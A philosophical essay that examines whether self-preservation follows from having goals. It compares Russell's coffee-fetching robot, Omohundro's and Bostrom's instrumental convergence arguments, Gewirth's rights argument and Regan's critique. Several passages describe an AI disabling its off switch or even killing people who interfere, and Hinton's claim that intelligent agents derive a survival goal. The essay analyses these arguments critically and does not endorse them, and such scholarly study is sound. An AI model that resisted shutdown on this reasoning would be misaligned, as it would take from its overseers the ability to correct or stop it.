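# Does self-preservation follow from having goals at all, or only from its usefulness for most goals?

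## The question and three claims that are easily confused

The usual example in discussions of self-preservation in machines is a robot whose only job is to fetch coffee. The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) put the difficulty this way on a lecture slide: "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." The line has become shorthand for the argument that the robot has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even though nobody gave it a fear of death. Russell had explained the reasoning in 2016, in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*. He wrote that a machine with a specific purpose will also wish to preserve its own existence, and that this wish is neither innate nor put there by humans, but "a logical consequence of the simple fact" that a dead machine cannot achieve its purpose. The robot therefore has a strong incentive to disable its own off switch, or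 even to kill anyone who might interfere.

Russell's remark can be read in at least three ways, and whether he is right depends on the reading. It could mean that any agent (anything that acts to bring something about) contradicts itself if it does not value its own survival. It could mean only that this robot is less likely to deliver the coffee if somebody switches it off on the way. Or it could mean that survival helps with so many different goals that most capable agents will tend to protect themselves, whatever their goals are. These readings are easy to confuse, and evidence that would settle one may have no bearing on the others.

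The readings come from two traditions that developed separately. The American philosopher Alan Gewirth argued in *Reason and Morality* (1978) that everyone who acts must value the conditions of acting, including life. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that advanced AI systems will protect themselves because doing so helps them achieve their goals, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) turned the idea into a general thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*. András Kornai (2014) seems to have been the first to discuss the two traditions together, in *Bounding the impact of AGI*.

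### The logical form of the three claims

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to reach a final goal. For the robot, fetching coffee is a final goal, while finding the door, keeping the battery charged and staying switched on are at most instrumental. Russell treats survival as instrumental. He says on another slide that death "isn't bad per se", it is just hard to fetch the coffee afterwards. He is answering people who think the problem goes away if designers leave out "human" goals such as self-preservation.

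The **structural claim** is that every agent, whatever its goals, must value its own survival or contradict itself. Gewirth made this claim about prospective purposive agents, meaning beings that act, or intend to act, voluntarily for purposes of their own. He held that every such agent must claim rights to freedom and well-being, because these are the necessary conditions of its action. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* explains that life belongs to the most basic level of well-being. A mountaineer and a tomato grower need very different skills, but both must be alive to pursue their goals. Since the claim covers every agent, one coherent agent that acts for a purpose and puts no value on its survival would refute it.

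The **single-goal claim** is much more modest. Take one given goal G that needs the agent to keep running. Then

P(G | the agent keeps running) > P(G | somebody stops it early).

(For goals that an agent can achieve to different degrees, expected attainment replaces probability.) The chess-playing robot in Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) is an example of this. If the goal is to play good chess, and a machine that is off plays no chess, then the machine should try to stay on. The argument depends on the second premise, that the goal can't be achieved without the agent. Anyone who grants that has little left to dispute, which may be why Omohundro finds it so odd that audiences dispute the argument.

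Even so, the single-goal claim supports a weaker conclusion than people usually draw from it. In *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence*, Russell describes a robot that has to bring coffee. It reasons that it can't bring any if it is dead, and concludes that it "must disable" its off-switch. Suppose the robot succeeds nine times in ten when nobody interferes, and there is a one in ten chance that somebody will switch it off before it gets back. Its chance of delivering the coffee is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Disabling the switch raises that to 0.9, a gain of nine percentage points, provided that doing so doesn't hinder the delivery in some other way. If it takes so long that the café closes, or prompts the owner to lock the robot away, the robot does better to leave the switch alone. The premises give the robot a reason to stay on, but they don't establish that it must disable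 the switch, because the strength of that reason depends on what else the robot could do and what the drawbacks would be.

The **convergence claim** is that the inequality above holds for most final goals in most situations, so most capable agents will tend to seek their own survival. This is Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis applied to survival. The thesis has two parts, and either could be false on its own. The first is that certain things raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". The second is a prediction that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue those things. Bostrom hedges both parts, though not always to the same degree. A "wide range" of goals might be fewer than half of them, whereas a few lines earlier he writes of "almost any" final goal. About survival, he claims only that agents that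 do not care about it intrinsically would still, under a fairly wide range of conditions, care about it instrumentally "to some degree".

A claim about most goals can be true despite rare exceptions. Omohundro allows for "perverse" goals, such as the goal of turning oneself off, and says they are not relevant to most real systems. His 2008 paper also allows for exceptions by defining a drive as a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". The problem is that "most" requires some way of counting goals, and there is no obvious one. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow supposes that an agent's intrinsic desires are picked at random and asks what instrumental rationality then recommends, which at least makes the claim precise enough to be shown wrong.

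| Claim | Quantifier | Force | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | All agents, whatever their goals | Contradiction | One coherent agent that puts no value on its survival |
| Single-goal | One given goal that needs the agent to keep running | Loss of expected attainment | Evidence that the goal fares as well without the agent |
| Convergence | Most goals in most situations | Statistical tendency | Evidence that goals indifferent or hostile to survival are common, or that capable agents do not act on its usefulness |

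The three claims cannot simply be ranked by strength. The convergence claim does not follow from the single-goal claim, because no number of true statements about chess and coffee shows how typical those goals are. Nor does the structural claim follow from the convergence claim, however rare the exceptions are. Yet the transcript published as Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, bases its general statement that AIs "will be self-protective" on the chess robot alone. The robot can't play chess once it is off, so being off is very bad by its own values, and it will act strongly to prevent that. Omohundro had said earlier in the talk that he did not care what the goal was, but the goal matters a good deal to the inference from one robot to all AIs.

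### Preconditions, commitments and conduct

An agent has to exist in order to act. The structural claim adds that an agent must also value whatever it cannot act without. Donald Regan, a critic who is otherwise sympathetic to Gewirth's method, denies that this follows in *Gewirth on Necessary Goods* (1999). His example is Zeke, whose sole purpose is to glorify the god Baal by performing the prescribed rituals. Zeke must be alive to perform them. But, using a distinction from the philosopher Bernard Williams, Regan argues that Zeke's project may be conditional. Zeke may want to worship Baal for as long as he lives, without wanting to live longer so that he can worship more. Life is then a precondition of everything Zeke does without being even an instrumental goal of his.

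The instruction "fetch the coffee" has the same ambiguity. One robot may have the goal that coffee arrives, and another the goal of fetching coffee whenever it is running. Both need power, and they would normally behave the same way. But being switched off would interfere only with the first robot's goal. The single-goal claim therefore depends on the exact content of the goal, which a short English instruction seldom specifies.

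What an agent is committed to can also differ from what it will do. Gewirth's argument is about commitment. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he tried to prove what all rational agents must hold about their freedom and well-being. An agent might fail to see that it must hold this, or might see it and act against it anyway. Kornai, who wants to use Gewirth's argument to restrain machines, concedes this. He says that anyone who disregards a strong argument suffers the pain of contradiction, but that this pain is "relatively mild" and agents live and function in a state of self-contradiction all the time.

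Bostrom wants to predict what different kinds of systems would do, so he deliberately talks about intelligence, by which he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, rather than "rationality". Capability matters in his thesis because a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice that survival would be useful to it. So the robot's owner could not learn from a sound proof of the structural claim whether the robot will guard its switch. Strong evidence for the convergence claim would help the owner a great deal, but it would not show that a robot indifferent to its own survival is making any error beyond bringing less coffee than it could.

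This difference matters for Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit, in principle, on what it might ultimately want. A superintelligent machine's only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on Boracay, and it might place no final value on its own survival.

The convergence claim is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, and Bostrom designed the two as a pair, with final goals free to vary while instrumental goals converge. The structural claim is harder to reconcile with the thesis. If it is true, some combinations of purpose and indifference are incoherent, and an agent that reasoned well enough would be led to abandon them. Gewirth adds to the difficulty by arguing that an agent that claims freedom and well-being for itself must grant them to every other agent. A machine that followed this reasoning could not consistently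 pursue a goal that required denying people either one. Kornai draws this conclusion explicitly, writing that if someone can show Gewirth's argument to be free of error, it will "trump" the orthogonality thesis for machines with enough reasoning ability to comprehend it.

Bostrom's prepared defence relies on his narrow use of "intelligence" to mean skill at means-ends reasoning. There may be moral facts that any fully rational agent would grasp and be moved by, but a machine could be superb at such reasoning and still lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp them. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about pain in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any pain that falls on a future Tuesday. His indifference may well be irrational, but he could plan brilliantly around it. The defence seems sound as far as predicting behaviour goes. It would fail if planning well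 required spotting contradictions in one's own values, and to some extent it must, since a planner whose aims defeat each other gets little done. But the contradiction that Gewirth alleges does not seem to be of that practical sort, since a robot could apparently have it and still carry out its task without error.

### A current version of the argument

In April 2026, a Quanta Magazine writer asked the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton whether Claude, Anthropic's language model, has a survival instinct. Hinton replied, in *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?*, that "any sufficiently intelligent agent that has the ability to create subgoals" will realise that it needs to survive to achieve the goals people gave it. Even if nobody gives it the goal of surviving, he said, "it will derive this goal".

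Hinton's statement combines all three claims. He uses "any", the quantifier of the structural claim. His reason, that the agent must survive to achieve the goals it already has, is the single-goal claim, which works only for goals that can't be achieved without the agent. His conclusion predicts what agents will come to want, as the convergence claim does, but the convergence claim supports only "most" and "tend to". Hinton also goes directly from "needs to survive" to having survival as a goal, and the case of Zeke counts against that step.

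Russell's Scientific American article describes a possible counterexample to the "any" in Hinton's generalisation. He proposes a machine whose purpose is to realise human values but which is uncertain what they are. This machine has a positive incentive to leave its off switch working, because the human will press it to prevent something contrary to those values. It can form subgoals as well as any other machine, and it can predict that it won't fetch coffee while it is off. If the design works as Russell describes, Hinton's generalisation is false as worded. Changing the wording to "most agents" and "will tend to" would fix this, but the claim would then need evidence about which goals agents actually have.

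Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, objected to the forecast when Quanta Magazine asked her about the argument. She said that a person asked for a cup of coffee does not start gathering all the resources in the world or doing everything they can to make sure that nobody stops them. Her objection does not affect the single-goal claim, since a person must also stay alive to bring the coffee. It has some weight against the convergence claim, because an agent can have an instrumental reason to survive and still do very little about it. But people are an imperfect test, because they have many other final goals that restrain them and, as Bostrom points out, they often seem to value survival for its own sake. It is therefore hard to infer from their behavior how an agent with a single goal and no such attachment to survival would act.

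Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist at the Basque research foundation Ikerbasque, rejects the idea that an agent cares about survival because it has other goals. He works in the enactive tradition, which roots thinking in the way living things keep themselves going. He told the magazine that for an AI to care about its survival, it would need something like a body, with parts that depend on one another and on the surroundings, and with nothing guaranteed. Such a system would care about existing first and about other people's tasks second, so survival would be its final goal and could not be merely a subgoal. Like the structural claim, this view ties survival to agency itself, but it bases the tie on physical organisation rather than on a contradiction in the agent's thinking. If he is right, the coffee robot as Russell describes it presumably cares about neither its survival nor the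 coffee.

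## Gewirth's deduction that an agent must value the conditions of its agency

Gewirth starts from something that nobody who acts can easily deny, that they are acting for a purpose, and tries to show what else they must accept as a result. He uses no premise about bodies, instincts or evolution. He wanted to reach the moral conclusion that everyone must recognise everyone's rights to freedom and well-being. The claim that an agent must regard its own life as good comes much earlier, and a reader can accept it while rejecting everything that follows.

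### The dialectically necessary method

Attempts to base ethics on facts about people usually run into Hume's Law, the principle that no "ought" follows from an "is". For example, the fact that people need food does not by itself imply that anybody ought to feed them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gewirth gets around this problem by starting from value judgements that agents already make when they act and working out what else those judgements commit them to.

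The method is dialectical because every step is a statement that an agent makes, or would have to make, from its own standpoint. It is necessary because Gewirth admits only statements that no agent can avoid. A judgement is therefore dialectically necessary when an agent must accept it or else deny that it is an agent. Deryck Beyleveld, whose book-length defence of the argument appeared in 1991 with a foreword by Gewirth, words the test a little differently in *Williams’ False Dilemma*. An agent must accept a maxim if and only if failing to accept it would mean failing to understand what it is to be an agent. He marks such judgements with brackets and a subscript:

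{p}ₐ = A must accept p, or fail to understand what it is for A to be an agent.

The brackets matter because {p}ₐ can be true when p is false. If the argument is sound, Gewirth has shown that all rational agents must hold that all agents have rights, which is not quite the same as showing that all agents have them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts this but gives Gewirth's reply that the distinction makes no practical difference, because what a rational agent ought to do is what it must accept that it ought to do. Likewise, the method can establish at most that each agent must regard its own life as good, which leaves open whether that life is good from any other point of view.

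The method also severely restricts Gewirth's premises. He cannot appeal to most people's love of life, or to a religion that forbids suicide, since some agent might have neither. This is why his critics often invent peculiar agents. A monomaniac is a fair counterexample to a claim about every agent, though he would be a weak one against a theory of normal human psychology.

### From a purpose to a necessary good

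Suppose that Marta sits down on Wednesday evening to sew a costume for her son, who is in the school play on Friday. According to Gewirth, she must accept the following statements, in this order:

1. I am sewing so that my son will have a costume.
2. His having a costume is good.
3. I cannot do this, or act successfully for any other purpose, without freedom and well-being.
4. My freedom and well-being are necessary goods, so I must have them.
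5. Other people ought not to take them from me, so I have a right to them.
6. I have this right simply because I am an agent with purposes.
7. Every agent with purposes has the same right.

Statement 1 describes an action, which for Gewirth is behaviour that is voluntary and purposive. If somebody else moved Marta's hands for her, the sewing would not be her action and the costume would not be her purpose. In statement 2, "good" means only worth achieving, by whatever standards the agent has. A burglar thinks getting into the house is worthwhile, and a glutton may think a meal worth having while knowing that it is bad for him. Marta may find school plays tedious and still think the costume worth making, as she shows by fetching the sewing box. Regan accepts this step, though he notes that not everyone does.

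Statement 3 sets aside whatever is peculiar to sewing. Marta needs thread and a pattern, while somebody writing a letter needs neither. Both of them need freedom, which is control over one's behaviour by one's own unforced and informed choice. Coercion and deception take it away, and so do compulsions and addictions. Both also need well-being, which covers the abilities and resources that successful action depends on. Gewirth divides well-being into three levels according to what each contributes to action:

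| Level | Contribution to action | Examples | Marta's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Makes action possible | Life, health, physical integrity, mental equilibrium, food, shelter, clothing | She is alive and well enough to sew |
| Nonsubtractive | Keeps the ability to act from shrinking | Freedom from theft, broken promises, slander and unsafe working conditions | Nobody steals her sewing machine |
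| Additive | Enlarges the ability to act | Self-esteem, prudence, courage, education, income | She can afford a dressmaking course |

When rights conflict, Gewirth gives priority to whatever is more necessary for action, so saving a life comes before protecting a sewing machine. Beyleveld points out that a good can count as a condition of agency even if its loss has no immediate effect. Food is an example, since Marta can still sew well on Wednesday evening with none in the house.

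Self-preservation enters at statement 4. The argument up to this point involves only Marta, and she would have to accept the statement even if she were the last person alive. In *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?*, Gewirth insists that the "must" in it is prescriptive, and more than a dispassionate remark about means and ends. Marta endorses having freedom and well-being herself. She makes no demand on other people until statement 5, and doesn't acknowledge that they can make the same demand on her until statement 7.

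Gewirth discusses self-preservation most explicitly in the same essay, in a reply to the philosopher Martin Golding. Golding had objected that an amoralist, who looks after himself and has no use for morality, need not talk about rights at all. Gewirth imagines that something threatens this man's life and that he can escape only by doing X. The amoralist will then accept "I ought to do X", where the "ought" is prudential, not moral. Gewirth derives this "ought" from the man's "commitment to maintaining his basic well-being", and says that he could reject it only if he were not even minimally rational or "conatively normal" (normal in what he strives for). A prudent man has such a commitment more or less by definition, but statement 4 is about every agent, so Gewirth still has to derive the commitment from statements 1 to 3.

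### From needing something to valuing it

Marta gets from statement 3 to statement 4 by a principle of instrumental reason. In Beyleveld's version, if having Y is necessary for pursuing or achieving a purpose E, then the agent ought to act to obtain or keep Y, or else give up E. The principle is hard to dispute. If Marta knows she can't finish the costume without more thread, but sees no reason to buy any and doesn't reconsider making the costume, it is hard to see in what sense she is still trying to make it.

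But the principle leaves her a choice. For some Y that every purpose requires, it yields only this:

For each purpose E: keep Y, or give up E.
Therefore: keep Y, or give up every purpose.

The unconditional instruction "keep Y" does not follow, however many purposes one adds. Someone who gave up every purpose would cease to be an agent, but the principle does not forbid that. Beyleveld includes this exception in his conclusion that I ought to defend my possession of the conditions of agency "unless (and only unless)" I am willing to suffer general damage to my ability to act. Marta cannot coherently be indifferent to what her action requires while she is acting or intends to act. This requirement does not apply to her merely because she is able to act, and Beyleveld states that an agent need not act to maintain its existence as an agent.

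Gewirth's reply to Golding has a similar qualification. He writes that the conditions of agency justify a person's claims on others so long as the person is an agent "and intends to continue to be one". Whether an agent can coherently intend to stop being one, as in suicide or self-sacrifice, is a separate question. In these passages, neither philosopher derives the intention to continue from the fact of acting alone.

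The principle also assumes that pursuing a purpose and achieving it have the same requirements. Marta has to be alive on Thursday to go on sewing. But her purpose is for her son to have a costume, and her mother might finish it if Marta died on Thursday morning.

Some goals can be achieved even if the agent is dead. Regan observes that the goal of avoiding severe pain does not commit anyone to being alive, because a dead person has achieved it. Someone who takes an aspirin for a headache must be alive to swallow it, but wanting to be rid of the headache is no reason to value being alive. Regan's fuller example is a woman named Joan who wants to be dead. He concludes that valuing a goal does not, in general, commit an agent to valuing everything it needs to pursue that goal. Gewirth's step from statement 3 to statement 4 assumes that it does.

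A defender could reply that agents want more than results. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the argument, every agent wants to succeed in her actions, so perhaps Marta wants to make the costume herself. Her death on Thursday would then defeat her purpose even if the boy had something to wear. Some purposes are like this, but many are not. A woman who runs to pull a child out of the road wants the child to be safe, and she would be content for somebody else to get there first.

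Even when a purpose requires the agent to be alive, it does so only for a limited time. The costume gives Marta a reason to live until Friday. She surely has reasons to live longer, but they come from other purposes, such as seeing her son grow up. Some purposes give the agent no reason to stay alive at all. Zeke, for example, wants to worship Baal only for as long as he happens to live.

Regan also gives more ordinary examples of such purposes than Zeke, such as eating at every three-star restaurant in France or breaking 100 at golf. He thinks breaking 70 is different, because any golfer with a serious chance of doing it would want to stay alive for it. He sees nothing in the usual conception of agency that guarantees an agent has even one project it wants to stay alive for.

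### "Whatever my purposes may be"

Gewirth could object that all this takes Marta's purposes one at a time. He held that an agent's general abilities matter more to its well-being than any particular purpose does, because they bear on everything it might do. Regan suspects that every attempt to prove something this strong involves a confusion over words like "whatever" and "regardless", and he separates two propositions:

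(a) Whatever purposes an agent has, the agent regards those purposes as good.

(b) Every agent has the attitude, "My purposes are good, whatever they are or might be."

The difference lies in where the quantifier stands. If "A holds that" introduces the content of an agent's own judgement, the two propositions have these forms:

(a) For every E: if E is A's purpose, then A holds that E is good.

(b) A holds that, for every E: if E is or were my purpose, then E is good.

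The first is Marta's statement 2 applied to everybody, and it doesn't imply the second. Marta thinks the costume is worth making because of what it is for. If she were a burglar, she would think burglary worthwhile, but she can know this without thinking burglary worthwhile now or wanting to keep burglary tools in case she takes it up. In Regan's view, anyone who holds (b) thinks their purposes are good because they are their own, which is either arrogance or a misuse of the word "good".

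The same confusion is possible about survival. "Whatever I want to do, I shall have to be alive to do it" is true of any living agent. But an agent can accept this and still reject "I must value being alive for the sake of whatever I might want to do", which is a claim about what the agent cares about.

Most of Regan's chapter concerns freedom, which is easy to divide into particular freedoms. Zeke needs the freedom to worship Baal, but he may regard worship of the rival god Marduk as an abomination and see no value in the freedom to practise it. Regan expects Gewirth to reply that freedom is a single general ability, so that if Zeke values it for one use, he values it for all. Regan finds this reply in Beyleveld's 1991 book and considers it hopeless for legal freedom, since many states have allowed one religion and banned others.

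He finds it more plausible for the inner power of choice, but argues that Zeke may have no use even for that. Perhaps Baal cares only that certain bodies make certain movements at certain times. Zeke would then be content for the priests to steer him through electrodes in his brain, and might prefer it, because he may prove weak-willed if he is free to choose. Zeke would no longer be an agent, but Regan answers that he might not care, and that being an agent now does not commit him to wanting to remain one. If so, losing his agency would serve Zeke's purpose better than keeping it, though his body would live on.

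Life is harder to divide by purpose than freedom is. If Marta stays alive until Friday in order to sew, she is also alive until then for chess and every other purpose. Gewirth's general description of the conditions of agency therefore fits life better than it fits freedom, which Regan mostly discusses.

A life can still be longer or shorter, so the dispute turns to what an agent must want for its future. Gewirth says that people claim freedom and well-being as prospective agents as well as present ones. Regan agrees that an agent must take some interest in the future, because actions take time, but he holds that its present purposes determine what it must want for that future. A woman whose only aim is to stop the Three Gorges Dam on the Yangtze will want whatever abilities may help her resist it in years to come. She does not want them for her own benefit, and her aim gives her no reason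 to want abilities that would serve only other purposes.

Gewirth denies that smoking is good for the smoker merely because he prefers it. Regan also argues that if the reason is that smoking damages general abilities the smoker might want for some purpose he has not yet thought of, then people ought to give up serious dance training too. Such training prevents them from developing many other capacities, perhaps more than smoking does. Regan calls this conclusion ludicrous. The obvious way to avoid it is to say that dancing is worth more than smoking, but Gewirth's method does not allow such judgements.

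In *Gewirthian Prudence, Generic Agency, and Moral Rights*, Bauhn (2024) gives the most direct defence of caring about purposes one doesn't yet have. He asks why a person with particular aims would identify with a "generic agent", who claims only the goods that every agent needs. His answer is prudence, in Aristotle's sense of deliberating well about what makes for a good life as a whole. A prudent agent knows by induction that she may have different purposes in the future, and she would want to be able to achieve those too. Someone who no longer wants what she wanted at twenty can expect to want other things at seventy. She therefore has reason to protect her health and freedom for the rest of her life, not only for as long as her current aims require them.

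This is a convincing description of Marta, and Regan is willing to grant something like it about the "normal" agent for the sake of argument. But an agent can expect to have other purposes without caring now whether it will achieve them. Regan's example is Zelda, a more tolerant worshipper of Baal, who wants to be free to convert to Marduk or Ishtar if she changes her mind. She doesn't want to be free to worship Dagon, because she thinks only a lunatic could. Zelda admits that she is fallible, but that doesn't show that converting to Dagon would be an improvement, and she may reasonably judge that it would be a sign that something had gone wrong. Regan concludes that Gewirth can only assume, not deduce, that an agent wants to pursue its future projects "whatever they might turn out to be".

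Bauhn's argument has a further difficulty with survival, because the later purposes he asks the agent to provide for will exist only if the agent survives. If Marta dies on Saturday, she will have no wishes at seventy that could be frustrated. The prospect of having such wishes gives her a reason to be healthy and free at seventy if she lives that long, but not a reason to live that long. For that, she has to want now to go on having purposes and achieving them. Most people do want this, but it is a wish to continue as an agent, the same wish that Gewirth and Beyleveld leave as a condition.

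### What kind of value survival has

Gewirth's phrase "necessary good" could describe several attitudes to survival. Marta might value staying alive as a means to each purpose that needs her alive, as a general means to whatever purposes she turns out to have, or for its own sake. Suppose the costume had been her only purpose, and the play is over on Friday night. If she valued survival only as a means to the costume, she would have no further reason to stay alive. If she valued it as a general means, she would still have one. If she valued it for its own sake, she would have a reason to stay alive even if she knew that she would never want to do anything again.

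Beyleveld calls the conditions of agency "categorically instrumental" needs. The needs are categorical because an agent has them whatever purposes it chooses, and instrumental because the conditions serve those purposes. This is the general-means reading, and he claims no more than that. He says a rational agent may well not want to continue as an agent for its own sake, and may want the conditions of agency only for its particular purposes. He also denies that agents necessarily want these conditions even as means. They ought to want them, and will if they respond rationally, but people do not always respond rationally, so a man who neglects his health is not a counterexample.

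After Regan's criticisms, Gewirth's argument shows only that an agent must value survival as a means to those of its present purposes that require it. Agents who also care about their future purposes can reach the more general attitude. Even Gewirth's defenders do not claim to have proved that an agent must value survival for its own sake. Regan points out that Gewirth himself cannot hold this view, because he regards suicide as permissible.

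This brings the result close to an instrumental one. Russell's robot has a reason to stay switched on because it has coffee to deliver, and Marta has a reason to stay alive because she has a costume to finish. Gewirth's argument adds the charge of incoherence. On Beyleveld's account, an agent that pursued a purpose, saw that the purpose required its survival and gave that fact no weight would have failed to understand what acting is, whereas on Russell's account a robot that ignored the danger of being switched off would be bad at its job.

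Beyleveld argues that the reason to accept the principle of instrumental reason is to be consistent with the idea that one is an agent, and that this reason is not itself instrumental. This does add something, but the incoherence comes from combining the purpose with the indifference, so an agent can remove it by dropping either. The argument also doesn't determine how much weight survival deserves against other things. Marta could drive to the shop on an icy road to buy buttons without contradicting herself.

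Gewirth's argument also differs from the convergence claim in its scope. Omohundro and Bostrom say that survival helps with most goals, since they are considering what it takes to achieve them, while Gewirth can say "all" because he is considering what it takes to act. Every action requires a living or working agent while the action lasts, but not every goal requires the agent to survive, as Marta's mother and the aspirin show. The condition Gewirth relies on is trivially present whenever anyone acts, and it doesn't by itself settle whether the agent has a reason to make the condition last.

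### The step to rights

Gewirth argues for statement 5 by contradiction. Suppose Marta denies that she has a right to freedom and well-being. Then she must also deny that other people ought not to interfere with her freedom and well-being. She must therefore accept that other people may take these away, and so that it is permissible for her not to have them. This contradicts statement 4, in which she accepted that she must have them. She can avoid the contradiction only by accepting that she has the right. At this stage the right is only prudential, because Marta bases it on her own needs and not on anyone else's.

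The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre accepts the argument as far as statement 4. He agrees that a rational agent who wills anything must will to have the conditions of acting, and he does not object to calling them necessary goods. But he denies that a right to them follows. If Marta has a right to something, other people ought not to interfere with her having it, but this does not follow from her needing it, wanting it or benefiting from it. Anyone who claims a right because of some characteristic must also grant it to everyone else who has that characteristic, but someone who only says they need something makes no such commitment.

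MacIntyre also thinks that claims to rights make sense only in societies with established rules for them, which many societies have lacked. Claiming a right in such a society would be like presenting a cheque in a place that had no money. Since agents can exist without such rules, he concludes that the concept of a right cannot be part of the minimal idea of a rational agent, and that Gewirth must have brought it in from outside.

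Gewirth partly answered MacIntyre's objection in his reply to Golding, who had suggested that rights depend on mutual agreement. Gewirth pointed out that slaves have claimed rights against their masters, and black South Africans against the defenders of apartheid, without any agreement between the parties. These cases show that a claim to a right can make sense even if the people addressed reject it. They do not fully answer MacIntyre because the masters and the defenders of apartheid lived in societies where rights were already well established, and they were usually quick to assert their own.

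Bernard Williams attacked the same step on different grounds. He argued that Marta has a reason to want her neighbour not to interfere with her, and the neighbour has a matching reason of his own, but neither reason gives the other person a reason to act. Beyleveld replies that they have one and the same reason, because each must defend the conditions of agency simply because of being an agent. Marta therefore cannot treat that reason as binding on her while dismissing it in her neighbour. This step is the most disputed part of the argument. Someone who sides with Williams or MacIntyre can still think that Marta has good reason to protect her own life, but not that Gewirth's argument gives her a reason to respect her neighbour's.

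If Marta does have the right, statements 6 and 7 extend it to everyone. She can't say she has it because she is a mother, since she would then have to accept that she would lack it if she were childless, and Gewirth has argued that no agent can accept lacking it. Her agency is the only ground left, and her neighbour is an agent too. The result is the principle of generic consistency, which requires her to act in accord with others' rights to freedom and well-being as well as her own. She may not lock her neighbour in his cellar to use his sewing machine, and she must help him if he falls down the cellar stairs, provided she can do so without a comparable loss to herself.

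Regan thinks this reasoning has some force against people who reserve rights for their own kind. If an Irish-American woman wants to climb Dhaulagiri, it would be arbitrary for her to deny other people the right to climb it, because her ancestry has nothing to do with what she wants. He thinks the reasoning has no force against someone who grants rights to everybody but only for certain purposes. Zeke, for example, allows all human beings to worship Baal but none to worship Marduk. He says that if he were a follower of Marduk, he should be put to death. He would no doubt object then, but he now thinks he would be mistaken to do so, and Regan finds no contradiction in this.

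## Whether giving up one's own survival is self-contradictory

Zeke would let the priests take over his body, and Regan's Joan wants to be dead. If agents like these contradict themselves, Gewirth's claim about every agent holds despite Regan's criticisms. If they don't, an agent can act without being committed to its own survival, and the structural claim that self-preservation follows from having goals at all is false.

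The contradiction would have to be performative, meaning a conflict between what someone says or aims at and what the act of saying or aiming presupposes. An ordinary contradiction, such as "It is raining and it is not raining," is false no matter who says or writes it. "I am not speaking" is false when someone says it aloud but can be true when written in a note.

### Saying "I do not exist"

The clearest performative contradiction is the sentence "I do not exist". The Finnish logician Jaakko Hintikka (1962), in *Cogito, Ergo Sum*, used sentences like it to explain why Descartes found "I think, therefore I am" so certain. Readers usually take Descartes to be inferring his existence from the fact that he thinks, but Hintikka put the weight on the act of thinking itself. He called a sentence p existentially inconsistent for a person a to utter if

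"p, and a exists"

is a contradiction of the ordinary kind. Suppose that p is "Marta does not exist". Her neighbour can say this and merely be wrong, because "Marta does not exist, and her neighbour exists" is consistent. Marta can't, because in her case the test gives "Marta does not exist, and Marta exists".

According to a note in the journal Mind, *Professor Hintikka on Descartes' "Cogito"* (1972), saying "I do not exist" shows that the statement is false. In *The cartesian cogito, epistemic logic and neuroscience*, Hintikka (1989) compared Descartes with Mark Twain, who declared that the rumours of his death were exaggerated. A remark about the weather would have refuted the rumours just as well, because Twain refuted them by speaking at all. In the same way, Descartes proves that he exists by trying to deny it.

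The proof establishes only that Marta exists while she is going through it, not that her existence is good or that she wants it to continue. Descartes noticed the time limit in the Discourse on the Method, where he wrote that if he had merely stopped thinking, he would have had no reason to believe that he existed during that time.

### What arguing presupposes

The German philosophers Karl-Otto Apel and Jürgen Habermas extended the idea from single sentences to the practice of arguing. Someone who argues that nobody should be moved by reasons is offering reasons and expects them to move people. Apel held that anyone who argues also accepts certain norms, such as treating the others as equals and not forcing them to agree. He counted a presupposition as ultimate if nobody could dispute it without self-contradiction and nobody could prove it without already assuming it.

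Habermas used the method more cautiously in his essay on discourse ethics (1983). In one of his examples, a speaker claims to have convinced somebody by lying. People can talk others into a belief with lies, but convincing them means giving them reasons, so the claim undermines itself. Habermas regarded his list of presuppositions as open to correction, and he denied that rules nobody can avoid while arguing must also govern what people do outside argument.

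Habermas also considered a sceptic who simply refuses to argue. He replied that the sceptic still lives among people who give reasons and expect them, and could escape this way of life only through suicide or serious mental illness. Habermas meant this as a point against the sceptic, but on his account suicide is a way of leaving the practice of giving reasons, along with everything that practice presupposes, and someone who leaves a practice is not contradicting it.

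The economist Hans-Hermann Hoppe, who wrote his doctorate under Habermas, extended the method to the body in A Theory of Socialism and Capitalism (1989). He reasoned that arguing requires a body and that each participant must have exclusive control of their own. He concluded that anyone who argues must accept that people own their bodies, since anyone who argued against such ownership would be relying on it. The economists Robert Murphy and Gene Callahan objected in 2006 that a debater needs only some parts of the body, and only during the debate. A slave can also argue with his master, which shows that arguing requires some actual control of the body but not a right to it.

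Even if Hoppe is right, his conclusion does not support the structural claim, because ownership normally includes the right to dispose of what one owns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Suicide* describes self-ownership as a popular basis for a right to end one's life, although other people may have claims that limit this right.

### The tense of the act

Speaking, arguing and moving one's body all require the agent to exist while it is doing them. The sentence "I do not exist" is self-defeating because it also refers to that time. If the times differ, the conflict disappears:

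| What the agent says or plans | When the agent has to exist | When the agent is supposed not to exist | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I do not exist" | While speaking | While speaking | Yes |
| "I shall not exist in the year 2200" | While speaking | In 2200 | No |
| "I will bring it about that I stop existing" | While acting | Afterwards | No |
| "I will stop existing tonight and finish the costume tomorrow" | Until the costume is finished | From tonight | Yes |

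The second sentence would be true if almost anyone alive today said it. The third differs only in that the agent causes the end instead of waiting for it. An act that lasts from t₁ to t₂ presupposes that the agent exists throughout that time. The aim of no longer existing requires only that the agent not exist at some later time t₃, so both conditions can hold.

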